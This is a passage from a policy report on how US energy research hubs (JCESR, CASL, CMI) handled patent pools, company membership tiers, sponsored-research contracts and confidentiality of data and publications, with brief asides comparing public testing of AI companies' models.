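VERA clearly needed several owners' software, because nobody could run the full simulation without all the parts. The claim is weaker for JCESR, which counted at least 18 possible designs for batteries beyond lithium-ion and 50 to 100 combinations of designs and materials. A company that builds a magnesium battery has no use for a patent on a lithium-sulfur one, so many of the patents in JCESR's pool were probably alternatives to each other rather than parts of one product. A pool of alternatives saves a buyer little bargaining, and it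 can even raise prices by giving one office control of technologies that would otherwise compete. US antitrust authorities are more suspicious of such pools for this reason.

When a product does need every patent, separate owners can charge too much even if bargaining is free. The French economist Augustin Cournot showed this in 1838 with copper and zinc, which are both needed to make brass. For example, a manufacturer might sell 100,000 batteries a year if it pays no royalties, and lose 1,000 of those sales for every dollar of royalty per battery. One office that licenses all the patents earns the most by charging $50 per battery. The manufacturer then sells 50,000 batteries, and the office collects $2.5 million a year.

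When three owners set their royalties separately, each does best by charging $25 if the other two do the same. The manufacturer then pays $75 per battery and sells only 25,000, so the owners collect $1.875 million between them. Each owner ignores the sales that the other two lose because of its royalty. With one office, the manufacturer pays less, customers get more batteries and the owners earn more.

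### Whether many patents really block research

In *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* (1998), the law professors Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg made the best-known argument that scattered ownership stops useful work. They warned of an "anticommons" in biomedical research, where so many people can forbid the use of a resource that it goes to waste. This is the reverse of the tragedy of the commons, in which too many people may use a resource and they exhaust it. Heller had earlier used the idea to explain why shops in Moscow stood empty in the 1990s while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Several agencies and firms each held some right over a shop, and any of them could block a tenant.

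Heller and Eisenberg feared that a drug developer would similarly need permission from the owners of many gene fragments and research tools. They doubted that the owners would solve the problem themselves, because bargaining is expensive, universities and companies want different things, and owners tend to overrate their own inventions.

JCESR's timing partly answers this objection. Members can agree more easily on how to license future results, because nobody has had a chance to overrate them yet. But the members' background patents already existed in 2012, and each owner had an opinion of what they were worth.

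Later studies found that patents block much less research than the theory predicts. John Walsh, Ashish Arora and Wesley Cohen (2003), in *Effects of Research Tool Patents and Licensing on Biomedical Innovation*, interviewed 70 people from drug and biotechnology companies, universities and other organisations. Almost none of them knew of a worthwhile project that patents on research tools had stopped. Researchers bought licences, found other methods, challenged doubtful patents in court or used the invention without asking.

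*View from the Bench* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2005) reports a survey of several hundred academic biomedical researchers. About 1% said that a patent had delayed a project by more than a month, and none had abandoned a project because of a patent. Few checked for patents before starting. They had more trouble getting materials, such as cell lines, from other scientists, who failed to meet about a fifth of their most recent requests.

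The surveys are good evidence that patents do not routinely stop laboratory research, and they weaken any claim that JCESR's scientists needed a pool to do their experiments. The evidence applies less well to selling products. University groups can ignore a patent because patent owners rarely sue them, but a company about to build a battery factory cannot take that risk. The surveys also covered biology rather than energy.

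The finding about materials fits CASL better, because scientists can't run a program until its owner gives them access, whereas they can infringe a patent without the owner's help. A single contact for software therefore removes a more serious obstacle than a single contact for patents.

Little research addresses this question for energy centres specifically. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Implications of Alternative Intellectual Property Rights Management Approaches* looked for a theory that would predict how different IP rules affect a research consortium. It concluded that nobody had applied existing theory to such cases and that this could not easily be done.

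### When one office pays for itself

A pool has to attract enough customers to justify its cost. Suppose each negotiation costs $20,000 and every product needs patents from three owners. A customer who deals with one office instead of three owners saves two negotiations, or $40,000. If writing the members' agreement and setting up the office costs $200,000, the pool breaks even with its fifth customer, but loses $120,000 if it has only two.

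In 2012, JCESR's members had not invented anything yet, so they could not know whether they would ever have five customers. They had another reason to sign the agreement, which was that it let their researchers exchange ideas without negotiating each time. That benefit starts on the first day, even if nobody ever buys a licence. Exchanging ideas freely would justify settling ownership and confidentiality early even in a hub that expects few sales, but it does not require a shared licensing office.

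### Whether companies will contribute their best patents

The claim that owners will be willing to contribute their patents is the most doubtful of the four. A company knows much better than its partners what its background patents are worth, and a pool that doesn't account for differences in value can lose its best patents one at a time.

If three companies own background patents that would earn $90,000, $60,000 and $30,000 a year if licensed separately, and pooling them adds no income, an equal split would give each company $60,000 a year. The owner of the best patent would lose $30,000 a year by contributing it, so it would stay out. The other two would then receive $45,000 each, so the owner of the $60,000 patent would leave as well, and only the weakest patent would remain in the pool. But if a combined licence is worth much more than the separate ones, even the owner of the best patent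 may gain by joining.

Organisations that work with companies often avoid the problem by asking them for less background IP. The Department of Energy (2023) still allows teams to leave background IP alone entirely. Karner (2019), in *NAATBatt IP Workshop*, described a battery industry consortium whose members disclose no background IP. He also set out the department's terms for a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party. The partners list their background IP in an appendix, and each may use the other's only for the agreed work. The US-China Clean Energy Research Center (CERC) also promised to protect its partners' background IP, according to CERC's *Intellectual Property*.

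These examples show that many companies prefer to keep control of their background IP, but they do not show what JCESR's members did. JCESR had more than 30 patents, and its licensing page offered "JCESR-developed" inventions without mentioning patents that members had owned before. Argonne may have included background patents when a customer needed them, but it is at least as likely that members contributed few that anyone wanted to license.

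A hub could attract better patents by paying each owner according to its patent's value. But somebody would have to value every patent, and the companies would argue over those values much as they would have over separate licences. CASL's approach is more modest and probably easier to copy. Its partners shared background IP for the joint work, stated their restrictions openly and kept the right to negotiate their own terms with outsiders.

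## What firms pay, decide and receive as members, affiliates or sponsors

Besides exchanging patents and software with a research centre, a company may pay it money or lend it engineers. In return, the company may want a say in the research, early news of results or a licence. JCESR, CASL and CMI arranged these exchanges differently, and CMI has described its arrangement most fully.

The Critical Materials Institute's *CMI Membership* describes three kinds of participant. A team member does research under a subcontract or pays part of a project's cost. An affiliate pays a small annual fee to follow the research. A sponsored research partner, or sponsor, pays for a project of its own. The table combines these definitions with the institute's *Membership Modes*, a chart for interested companies.

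| | Team member | Affiliate | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Cash, staff time or materials for a CMI project | $500 or $2,500 a year | The cost of its own project, or a share of it |
| Influence | Helps to set research priorities | May comment | Helps to define its own project only |
| Information | First look at inventions, and all meetings | Early notice of inventions, newsletters, webinars and the annual meeting | Results of its own project, with CMI's newsletters and meetings on request |
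| IP rights | A share under the IP management plan, and an option to license | None | Negotiated for each project |

CMI is inconsistent about how much influence affiliates have. In its membership description, CMI invites affiliates to provide input, but in its chart only team members have input to the research programme. This probably means that affiliates can comment, but CMI doesn't promise to act on their comments.

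### Partners and affiliates at JCESR

Four of JCESR's 14 team members, which it called partners, were private. The heads of all 14 sat on the Governance Committee, which Argonne's director chaired. The U.S. Department of Energy's case study describes management by consensus, with strong leadership from Argonne. The four private partners could not have outvoted the ten laboratories and universities. JCESR's director and his deputies made the operational decisions and wrote the annual research plans.

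Each private partner did work that matched its business. Dow worked on making battery materials, Applied Materials on manufacturing processes and equipment, and Johnson Controls on prototypes. The Clean Energy Trust put JCESR in touch with entrepreneurs and investors. The partners learned early which battery designs looked promising, though the IP plan gave them no exclusive rights in advance. A company could also do funded research without being a partner, as United Technologies Research Center did.

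The affiliates included large companies, start-ups, venture capital firms, trade associations and universities. JCESR had 45 affiliates at its launch in January 2013 and more than 80 two years later. Some were possible research collaborators, and others thought they might want to license JCESR's inventions. JCESR held annual events for them, as well as regional meetings about the obstacles to selling new kinds of batteries. By 2015 it had held two of the regional meetings, in Urbana, Illinois, and Buffalo, New York, and planned seven more. The U.S. Department of Energy's account mentions no affiliate fee.

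Affiliates had no vote but had some influence. Towards the end of its second year, JCESR chose four prototype designs to develop. It named affiliates, along with its industrial partners and advisory committees, as "key players" in deciding what the prototypes had to achieve. This is plausible, because a utility knows better than a chemist how long a grid battery has to last. But JCESR gave no example of a decision that an affiliate changed.

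### Team membership at CMI

A company that joins CMI as a team member signs a Member Agreement, which contains a non-disclosure agreement and the IP management plan. It also negotiates a budget and a scope of work with specific deliverables, and CMI's director must approve both.

The Critical Materials Institute's *Technology Transitions Case Study* (2015) gives the fullest account of what companies received in return. Every industrial team member could send a representative to an Industry Council, which helped CMI's managers set the research agenda and plan how to commercialise discoveries. Council members could receive a non-exclusive licence to use CMI's federally funded inventions in their own research. They also had a six-month option to negotiate a commercial licence.

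Suppose Ames invented a magnet alloy that needs less dysprosium. A motor maker on the Council could test the alloy in its own laboratory under the research licence and use the six-month option to negotiate the right to sell motors containing it. The option did not fix a price, so the company could still lose the alloy if it and the owner failed to agree. Six months is also short for a new material, and the motor maker might have to commit before it knew how the magnets would age.

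It is unclear whether affiliates could use these rights. CMI offered them to the whole Council, which included two members the affiliates elected. Under CMI's current chart, affiliates have no IP rights.

Team members could own what they invented themselves. The U.S. Department of Energy (2013) issued a class patent waiver for all current and future CMI subcontractors that needed one, such as General Electric.

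A new team member needed the unanimous approval of existing members, so a company could in principle keep out a competitor. Affiliates needed only the director's approval.

The Critical Materials Institute (CMI) reported that many candidate companies were unable or unwilling to accept certain IP clauses or other provisions, and that it could not always persuade them that membership was worth it. This is rare evidence about companies that stayed away, and it suggests that contract terms deter some companies from joining. CMI did not say which clauses were unacceptable or how many companies it lost.

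### What an affiliate's fee buys

CMI's first affiliate programme was more complicated than the present one. It had two levels, Full and Observing, and the price also depended on whether the organisation was a start-up, had fewer than 500 employees or was larger. An early announcement on Mining.com, *U.S. Department of Energy’s Critical Materials Institute offers membership program*, listed licence options and early access to research results among the benefits, which varied by level. Five companies, a university and the standards body ASTM International had joined by 2015.

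CMI replaced this programme in November 2015 with a single, cheaper level. Ames Laboratory announced that US start-ups, non-profits, universities and federally funded research centres would pay $500 a year, federal agencies would join free, and everyone else would pay $2,500. Alex King, CMI's director, said that manufacturers' feedback helped turn research into products sooner and that he wanted to make such collaboration more accessible. The announcement did not give the old prices.

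The cheaper membership also offered less, as its advertised benefits no longer included licence options. Affiliates would instead get priority notice of inventions available for licensing, as far as the rule on fairness of opportunity allowed, along with a newsletter every two weeks and a monthly webinar. They could also recruit CMI's students, look for partners for new funding bids and take part in the Industry Council. Ten organisations joined in the first five months, bringing the total to 19, according to Ames Laboratory's *Critical Materials Institute Gains Ten Industrial and Research Affiliates* (2016).

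The Critical Materials Institute still charges $500 or $2,500 for membership, so inflation has lowered the real price over the past decade. The lower fee now applies to businesses with fewer than 25 employees. Affiliates still have slightly less access than team members. At the September 2026 annual meeting, team members could attend from Tuesday morning but affiliates only from Tuesday afternoon, according to the institute's *2026 CMI Annual Meeting* (2026).

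The opening clauses in Law Insider's *Common Contracts* show that an affiliate signs its agreement with Iowa State University, the contractor that runs Ames. The agreement sets out the benefits and what the affiliate must keep confidential. It is separate from the IP management plan that team members sign, so hearing about a new alloy in a webinar gives an affiliate no right to use it.

Some affiliates took an active role. In 2014, ASTM International signed a member agreement and a memorandum of understanding on developing standards for critical materials (ASTM International, 2014). Such standards let buyers and sellers agree on what they mean by, for example, a given grade of neodymium.

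### CASL's Industry Council and trials

CASL used an Industry Council to involve companies beyond its founding partners. According to CASL's *Industry Council*, its chairman was John Gaertner, a technical executive at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) who also belonged to CASL's management team. At one point the Council had 17 member organisations, including fuel vendors, owners of nuclear plants, engineering firms and computer companies. CASL's leaders and board helped select them and aimed for a cross-section of the industry.

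The Council met twice a year and held webcasts in between. If a recommendation had strong support among the members and CASL could accommodate it, CASL's staff tracked it as an action item until they resolved it. Members reviewed the requirements for the VERA software and explained how their engineers carry out an analysis, so that VERA would fit into that work. They also advised on which computers and operating systems it should run on. CASL's *Keeping It Real* credits them with meaningful changes to what the centre delivered. Members could in turn prepare their own procedures for software they might later use.

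The Council also helped to choose the first practical trials. A trial had to address a current problem in the industry, use VERA's advanced features and be likely to give useful results. CASL and the Council's members drew up six candidates and ranked them together. The top-ranked trial concerned an accident in which a reactor loses its cooling water. The pumps that recirculate the water can then carry loose fibres into the core, where they may block the flow between the fuel rods. CASL's staff prepared the trials on the national laboratories' computers, so companies did not need a supercomputer to take part.

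CASL later moved some trials of its VERA software into the companies by setting up early installations, called "test stands", at Westinghouse, EPRI and the Tennessee Valley Authority. All three were founding partners, so the companies with the closest ties to CASL were the first to gain experience with VERA. Westinghouse used its installation to simulate the start-up of its AP1000 reactor.

### Contracts for sponsored work

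A company that wants research on its own problem can sponsor a project instead of joining the Critical Materials Institute (CMI). The company and CMI's researchers agree on the scope, budget and timeline. After CMI approves the project, the company must sign one of two contracts with Ames or another of CMI's national laboratories before work begins, according to the institute's *CMI Sponsored Research*. The contract sets the IP terms for that project.

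The first option is a CRADA, under which the laboratory and the company work together. Ames Laboratory's *Cooperative Research & Development Agreements (CRADA)* explains that they share costs and pool their results. Both can contribute staff and equipment, but the laboratory cannot give the company money.

The second is a Strategic Partnership Project (SPP), which DOE used to call Work for Others. The outside party usually specifies the work and the laboratory's staff carry it out in their own facilities, according to Ames Laboratory's *Ways to Partner with Us*.

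DOE introduced a third contract, the Agreement for Commercializing Technology, as a pilot in 2012. The laboratory's contractor signs it in its own name and can charge extra for accepting more of the financial risk. The contractor can also promise a result, whereas a laboratory normally promises only to do its best. CMI's instructions for sponsors mention only the CRADA and the SPP.

The usual terms are as follows, though the parties can negotiate many of them:

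| | CRADA | SPP | Agreement for Commercializing Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company and the laboratory, or the company alone | The sponsor | The sponsor, often with a fee for the contractor |
| Who does the work | Both | The laboratory | Mainly the laboratory |
| Who owns inventions | Each party owns what its employees invent, and the company gets an option to license the laboratory's inventions | Usually the sponsor | Negotiated |
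| Who may see the results | Both parties at first, with up to five years' protection for new data | The sponsor, which can usually keep its data private | Negotiated |

The government normally keeps a licence to the inventions under all three, although under an Agreement for Commercializing Technology it may cover only research.

The mining company Rio Tinto started a programme with CMI in 2016 to look for ways to recover critical metals as by-products of its mining and refining. Suppose such a project costs $1 million. Under an SPP, the company would pay the full cost and would usually own any new extraction process. Under a CRADA, it might contribute $500,000, partly as ore samples and engineers' time, and the laboratory would contribute the rest. The company would own only what its engineers invented, with an option on the laboratory's share.

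As a team member, the company might contribute $200,000 and CMI would pay the other $800,000. But the results would come under CMI's shared IP plan, and other members would also get a first look at them. Rio Tinto evidently found these terms acceptable, since it and its subsidiary US Borax were team members when CMI's second term ended in 2023, according to the partner list on the Critical Materials Institute's *Tougher SmCo Magnets*.

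A company will tend to pay for an SPP when the results would give it an advantage over competitors, and to join the centre when the whole industry shares the problem.

### Whether paying partners steer public research

Some centres openly give more influence to members that pay more. CITeR, a university centre for research on identification technology, chooses projects partly by a vote weighted by fees, and CITeR's *Become a Member* notes that members often pay more than the base fee to gain influence. The composites institute IACMI charges ordinary industrial members $1,750 to $17,500 a year. Premium members pay $50,000 or more and also help govern a pool of project money, and each further $50,000 buys more representation, according to IACMI's *Become A Member*.

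CMI depended much less on its companies' money, since its whole cost share was only about 4% of the total. Affiliate fees mattered even less. CMI had 49 affiliates in 2023, and if all of them had paid the higher fee, the total would have been $122,500 a year, or about 0.5% of the $25 million a year that CMI received from DOE in 2015.

The companies' influence on the Critical Materials Institute (CMI) came from their advice, which CMI sought. CMI particularly valued industrial partners for identifying research it should not pursue. Such advice can save years of work if a company knows a process will never be cheap enough. But it is the hardest kind of influence to check, because a project that never starts produces no results to examine. For example, a mining company might sincerely doubt a recycling method that would also reduce demand for its ore.

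CMI had several safeguards against this. It chose its first team members partly because they had no conflicts of interest. The Industry Council could advise, but CMI's leadership team reviewed each project every year and could change or end it. All the laboratories and universities had seats on the Advisory Board, whereas the companies had only elected representatives. DOE brought in outside experts for an annual review and checked progress every quarter.

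CMI also found that project teams worked best with more than one company, ideally a producer of a material and a possible user. It recommended this pairing so that an invention would have both a maker and a customer. This should also limit bias, since a magnet maker and its customer want different things from a new alloy.

The fairness-of-opportunity rule adds a safeguard for licensing. Under it, Ames Laboratory (2010) promised to take all reasonable measures to widely publicise technologies ready for transfer and opportunities for exclusive licences and joint research. But the rule doesn't affect which research the centre does.

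Disclosing the advice itself would help more. CASL posted detailed minutes and the presentations from its Industry Council's meetings on the Council's website. Anyone with access to these records could compare what the companies asked for with what CASL did.

The companies clearly influenced the research agenda, but there is little basis for saying that they harmed it. None of the three centres published evidence that a company had skewed the research to its own advantage, though none published a systematic search for such cases either. CASL's first trial concerned a safety problem that mattered to the public as well as to plant owners.

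Medical research gives more reason to worry, because drug trials that the manufacturer pays for favour the drug more often than other trials do. Those trials test the sponsor's own product, whereas a battery maker in JCESR could save money by learning early that an electrolyte would fail. A frontier AI developer would be closer to the drug company if a public centre studied whether the developer's model was dangerous. An advisory council of developers could still tell researchers which experiments are technically feasible, but it would be risky to let the council block a study or to keep its advice secret.

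### Whether cheap affiliation buys little commitment

An organisation that pays $500 a year has little to lose by ignoring the centre or leaving it. The membership lists of the Critical Materials Institute (CMI) allow a rough test of whether low fees lead to high turnover. The table compares the companies listed as team members and affiliates at the end of CMI's second term in 2023 with those listed now. Five companies were on both lists in 2023, so they count in both rows.

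| Status in 2023 | Companies | On either current list |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate | 38 | 12 |
| Team member | 36 | 8 |

Most of the affiliated companies left, but so did most of the team members, which had made a much larger commitment. The affiliates' low fee is therefore unlikely to be the main reason they left. A new five-year term brings new projects, and a company whose project has ended may see no reason to sign up again. Some of the missing companies may also have closed, merged or changed their names.

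Affiliates seem to stay longer within a term. Of the 12 affiliates on an earlier Critical Materials Institute (CMI) list for the current term, 11 are still on the present list of 38. The recycling company Phinix has been on CMI's affiliate lists since at least 2015.

Affiliates can also become team members. The rare-earth producer MP Materials, the start-up Phoenix Tailings, the lighting company Current and the National Energy Technology Laboratory were only affiliates in 2023 and have since joined the team. They might have joined anyway, but a cheap affiliate membership gave them a chance to get to know CMI's researchers first.

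An active affiliate also pays for its employees' time. An engineer who attends 12 one-hour webinars and three eight-hour days of the annual meeting spends 36 hours. At $100 an hour, that time costs the company $3,600, which is more than the highest fee. An affiliate that never attends pays only the fee, and CMI does not publish attendance figures that would show how many do this. JCESR did count attendance at its affiliate events, which is a better measure of interest than the number of affiliates.

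A higher fee would probably remove some inactive affiliates, but it could also deter small companies that know a lot about one material. CMI considered even an informal connection with a company better than none, although it could make IP harder to manage and control. A centre that needs a company's materials, data or engineers has to get them through a team membership or a research contract, because an affiliate has not promised to provide them.

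## Keeping company information confidential while publishing research

When a company shares materials or data with a centre, its wish to keep them secret can conflict with the scientists' need to publish. DOE and the centres handled this with rules on who may see which information, and for how long.

### Four kinds of confidential information

The rules depend on where the information came from and why it is sensitive.

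| Information | Legal basis | Marking | Who may see it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets a company brings in | Trade secret law and the company's contracts | The owner labels what it shares and lists what it withholds | People who have promised confidentiality | While it stays secret, unless the contract sets a shorter limit |
| Data made with public money | A special data statute, applied through the award | A protected-data notice on every copy | The government, and evaluators and team members who promise confidentiality | Up to five years |
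| Inventions awaiting a patent filing | Patent law, including 35 U.S.C. 205 | Usually a confidential invention report | The inventors, their employers and DOE's patent staff | A reasonable time for filing |
| Information under export or security rules | Export control and national security law | A warning on the page or file | People whom the law or a government licence allows | Until the government lifts the restriction |

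Marking confidential passages matters because the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including a competitor, request a federal agency's documents. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the agency obtained from outside the government, but the agency has to know which passages qualify. In its 2012 call for the battery hub, the U.S. Department of Energy told applicants to put a notice on the cover sheet, mark each sensitive page and bracket or highlight the sensitive lines. Reviewers from outside the government had to sign non-disclosure agreements before reading an application.

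A company that wins an award can often withhold its older secrets. The Department of Energy's (DOE) 2023 terms for the carmakers' battery consortium let a company withhold data and software it developed at its own expense. The company must identify what it is withholding and instead supply "form, fit, and function" data, such as a part's size, connections and performance, so that another engineer can use the part without learning how to make it. DOE may inspect the withheld data at the company's site for up to three years after accepting the final deliverables, to check that the data qualify for withholding.

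An invention needs secrecy for a much shorter time. US law gives inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent, but many other countries give them none, so the owner can lose its foreign rights if a paper appears before the application is filed. Lawyers can often file a provisional US application within days or weeks, and the authors can then publish. The consortium's terms also require the company to promptly report any manuscript that describes an invention made under the award.

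Partners cannot waive export rules as they can their own confidentiality terms. Showing a controlled file to a foreign colleague can count as an export even inside the United States. Research that scientists intend to publish openly is generally exempt. A short review to remove company secrets or allow a patent filing does not normally end this exemption, but a sponsor's power to block publication can, which may create an export problem for the whole team.

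### The five-year rule for new data

Data produced in a hub would be hard to keep confidential under the ordinary rules. Suppose a national laboratory measures how the amount of an additive affects a battery's life. Because the government did not get the data from a private company, the usual exemption for company secrets may not apply. DOE's standard terms would also normally give the government unlimited rights in the data, including the right to publish them.

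The U.S. Department of Energy's hub call allowed a hub to keep data from the public for up to five years after their development if the data would have counted as a trade secret or confidential commercial information had a private party supplied them. Members could negotiate wider access for one another. They could also agree in advance which data to release immediately and which data everyone would treat as protected.

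Under the Department of Energy's 2023 terms, a company needs DOE's agreement to claim protection for its data, and must put a notice on every copy, including partial ones. DOE may show the data to evaluators and to other teams in the same programme if they promise confidentiality. The company can release the data at any time. Protection also ends early if the data become public without a breach of confidence, or if someone without access to them produces the same data and releases them freely.

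The award lists four categories that the company can never claim as protected:

- general test results that demonstrate a breakthrough, milestone or achievement
- general data on progress towards DOE's technical targets
- research data in publications that result from the work
- data in the company's quarterly reports.

DOE can announce that a company's new battery survived 1,000 charging cycles without revealing how the company made it. The company has to keep the recipe out of its quarterly reports, because a recipe included there would lose its protection.

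The rule for a CRADA is similar but has broader exceptions. At a 2019 workshop held by the battery trade group NAATBatt, Karner said that either the laboratory or the company can designate new data as protected for five years. The protection does not cover what the partners must disclose in a publication, or the government's use of the data in its other projects. The partners must also write a final report.

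Karner's summary gives the same five-year limit for proprietary information that a party designates under a CRADA. This is a serious drawback for a company that needs to keep a recipe secret for 20 years. Such a company should negotiate a longer period or keep the recipe out of the project.

### From measurement to release

Suppose a battery company works under terms like those of 2023 and tests an additive in its cells. The dates are invented.

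| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | Engineers measure battery life at five concentrations of the additive | The five years begin |
| 30 April 2025 | The company's quarterly report gives the best battery life | DOE may release that figure |
| 2 June 2025 | The company sends DOE the full data but leaves the notice off one file | DOE may use and release the unmarked file |
| 1 October 2025 | The company asks to add the missing notice | DOE may agree, if nobody has released the file |
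| 15 September 2026 | A journal publishes part of the data with the company's consent | The published data lose protection |
| 3 March 2030 | The five years end | The government may release the rest of the data it holds |

The company had six months from delivery, until 2 December 2025, to ask DOE to add the missing notice. It would have to show that it had left the notice off by mistake, and DOE would not be liable for anything it had already released. A company can also mark too much, and if DOE questions a notice, the company normally has 30 days to justify it.

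Each measurement has its own deadline for release. If the engineers repeat the test on 1 February 2027, those results can stay confidential until 1 February 2032, even if the project ends in 2029. Somebody has to record when the team first produced each set of data so that the team knows when to release it.

When protection ends, the government may release the data it has received, but the company does not have to publish anything. DOE can order more of the data made under the award until three years after it accepts the final deliverables. The company can keep any data that DOE never orders in its own files indefinitely. A centre that wants a public archive should therefore require the company to deliver the data during the project.

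A five-year confidentiality period may be too short for a company whose new battery takes ten years to reach the market. But a doctoral student who can't publish the data during that period without the company's consent might finish her degree before it ends, so she needs an agreement on what she may publish earlier.

### Non-disclosure agreements and publication review

According to the Department of Energy's 2015 case study, CASL's non-disclosure agreement covered members' background information, research plans and discussions. Owners had to identify proprietary information when they disclosed it, even in conversation, and then confirm this in writing. A fuel design mentioned in conversation might have had no protection if its owner never sent the written confirmation.

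Publication review comes later, after a paper has been written. Under DOE's model CRADA, the template its laboratories adapt for each partner, each side sends the other its proposed papers and talks in advance, and the other side has 30 days to object. University contracts commonly allow 30 to 60 days for review, plus some extra time to file a patent application.

Under the model CRADA, authors must consider every objection the partner raises to a paper and may not unreasonably refuse to address it. They need the partner's written permission only if the paper contains proprietary information, export-controlled information or material that could prevent a patent. In practice, a partner can have its secrets removed from a paper, but it can only delay the description of an invention until someone files a patent application.

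Suppose the doctoral student in the earlier electrolyte example sends the company her paper on the additive on 1 May. By 31 May, the company asks her to remove the electrolyte's exact composition and to wait two weeks while its lawyers file a patent application on the additive. She can do both and still publish in June, calling the mixture "electrolyte A", but without the composition other chemists could not fully reproduce her experiment.

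A company may want a researcher to omit from a joint paper that 30% of its battery cells failed. This case is hard because the failure rate is a finding of the joint work, but the company could argue that the performance of its unreleased battery is proprietary. A contract that defines proprietary information as anything the company marks would let it remove the main result. A better contract would name what the company may remove, such as formulas and manufacturing steps, and state that failure rates are publishable. The same issue arises when a public body tests an AI company's model.

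### CASL's rival vendors and shared code

CASL had a harder task than a battery hub. Its Industry Council included Westinghouse, Areva, Global Nuclear Fuel, Babcock & Wilcox and NuScale, which all sell reactors or fuel. Its VERA software combined code from several owners, and its scientists needed data from working power plants to test it.

At Council meetings, CASL tried to discuss only information that was already open, which allowed it to publish the minutes. According to the Department of Energy, members still had to sign the non-disclosure agreement, which covered anything confidential that a member mentioned.

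CASL recommended a technology control plan for its own staff, with compulsory training and procedures for storing, processing and sending proprietary or export-controlled data. CASL's managers listed the plan among their lessons from running the hub, most of which emerged in the first 18 months. A new centre would be wise to write its plan before any partner sends data.

#### Separating company code from VERA

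VERA depended on company software at first. Its December 2010 version included ANC and VIPRE-W, two industry codes for calculating how a reactor core behaves, according to slides the hub's director presented at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in July 2014. Another industry code, BOA, followed in 2012. CASL later replaced these with codes from its laboratories and universities. By 2014 it listed the industry codes as inactive, although it kept VERA compatible with them where possible.

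Under this arrangement, a company could connect its own code to VERA on its own computers without giving that code to other users. The change also made VERA much easier to release, because CASL did not need a reactor vendor's permission to distribute the vendor's main design software. CASL did not give secrecy as its reason for the change, and it may have mattered more that the newer codes modelled individual fuel rods in more detail.

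CASL's test stands, which were early installations of VERA at companies, gave those companies a similar advantage. An engineer at Westinghouse could run VERA on a Westinghouse reactor design without sending the full design to a competitor. The company then wrote a report on its analysis and any faults it found in the code. CASL planned the first test stand outside its founding partners for Areva, a direct competitor of Westinghouse, in 2015.

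#### Publishing tests against plant data

To persuade engineers to trust VERA, CASL had to compare the software's predictions with measurements from real reactors. Several employees of its industrial partners served as "challenge problem integrators", each leading the work on one practical problem. They also worked with managers at their own companies to find experimental data that the companies could release to CASL. Insiders were well suited to this because they knew both what the scientists needed and what would worry the company's lawyers.

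The Tennessee Valley Authority supplied data from Unit 1 of its Watts Bar plant. CASL's public list of reports includes March 2013 specifications for a series of test problems that progress from a single fuel rod to a whole reactor core. That July, CASL announced that it had simulated the full reactor and that the plant's data had confirmed VERA's accuracy, according to Oak Ridge Today's *CASL milestone validates reactor model using TVA data* (2013).

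The announcement was too broad. A year later, the slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory gave results for the reactor's initial start-up, when it produces almost no power. The calculated effect of the control rods differed from the measured effect by 3.3% on average. The same slides still listed comparing the full-power simulation with plant measurements as a next step.

The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, has since turned CASL's problems into an international benchmark that teams can use to test other reactor codes. Participants must return a form accepting the conditions before they receive the full specifications (OECD NEA, *TVA WB1 conditions for release 2020*, 2020). This lets outside researchers check CASL's work without everything being made public.

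One of the benchmark's five exercises, on the reactor at full power early in its first fuel cycle, has no measurements from the utility, so participants compare their results with another simulation. OECD NEA does not say whether the measurements were confidential or unavailable. Either way, agreement in this exercise shows only that two programs give similar answers, which doesn't establish that either matches the plant.

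CASL also published some findings that could embarrass a supplier. Its final report examined fuel rods that had failed at Watts Bar during two earlier fuel cycles. Engineers had blamed the way fuel pellets press on their metal casing when power changes. CASL's simulations pointed instead to another cause, such as a manufacturing defect that left pellets with pieces of their surface missing. The case is encouraging, although the public cannot tell whether the partners held back other findings.

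Some of CASL's tests required less disclosure. CASL made "blind" predictions for the start-up of Watts Bar Unit 2 and of the first four AP1000 reactors in China, meaning its modellers calculated the results before seeing the measurements. In such tests, a plant owner can keep most of its data confidential and publish only the size of the prediction errors, but outsiders then have to trust the owner's account of its measurements.

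#### Clearing reports for release

CASL's reports opened with a short form on which the authors declared whether any pages contained export-controlled, proprietary or otherwise sensitive information. In CASL's final report, the authors declared that none did.

The markings were not always consistent. *VERA Core Physics Benchmark Progression Problem Results for VERA 3.6* (Andrews, Gordon and Godfrey, 2017) compares VERA's results with those of other software and with measurements from Watts Bar. The form in the report lists no restricted pages, but a line on the cover places the report under CASL's non-disclosure agreement. The line was probably standard text that nobody removed. The report is now public, so the mistake did little harm, but staff who often see warnings on harmless documents may start to ignore them.

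Nuclear companies had a stricter method available from their work with the safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A company can file a complete report for the regulator's staff and a public version with the proprietary passages removed. Westinghouse and the Tennessee Valley Authority did this for a Watts Bar analysis in 2023. Preparing two versions takes more work, but readers can see where something is missing.

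### A consortium that shares no background IP

The Consortium for Battery Innovation, which Karner described at the 2019 workshop, avoids most of these problems because its members disclose no background IP. It funds "pre-competitive" research on questions that matter to the whole industry rather than to one company's product.

The consortium's rules on results are much stricter than DOE's. Only members may use the research data and reports, and nobody may share them with non-members. Researchers must disclose every potential invention to the consortium, which has the first right to file for a patent. The rules that Karner summarised contain no equivalent of DOE's five-year limit.

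This arrangement is simple and probably makes it easier for competitors to join. If the consortium studies why a common type of electrode corrodes, all members can use the findings without revealing their own recipes. But it would have failed at CASL, because nobody can test a reactor simulation without data from a reactor. It is also a poor model for publicly funded research, since taxpayers would pay for results that only members could read.

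### How often companies delay or withhold publication

None of this shows how often companies use their rights over publications. According to the Department of Energy, CASL had produced more than 1,300 papers, technical reports and invited presentations by mid-2015. Confidentiality did not stop its researchers from sharing work, but the total does not show what they left out or how long they waited to publish.

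*University-Industry Research Centers in the United States* (Wesley Cohen, Richard Florida and Richard Goe, 1994) surveyed about 500 centres. About 53% let companies delay publication, and 35% let companies delete information from papers. These powers were common in the early 1990s, but companies may rarely have requested the deletions that centres allowed.

*Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (1997), by David Blumenthal and colleagues, surveyed American life scientists about their own work. Of the 2,167 who replied, 19.8% had delayed publication by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Their reasons included applying for patents, protecting a scientific lead and slowing the spread of unwelcome results. The survey also found that 8.9% of respondents had refused to share results with other university scientists.

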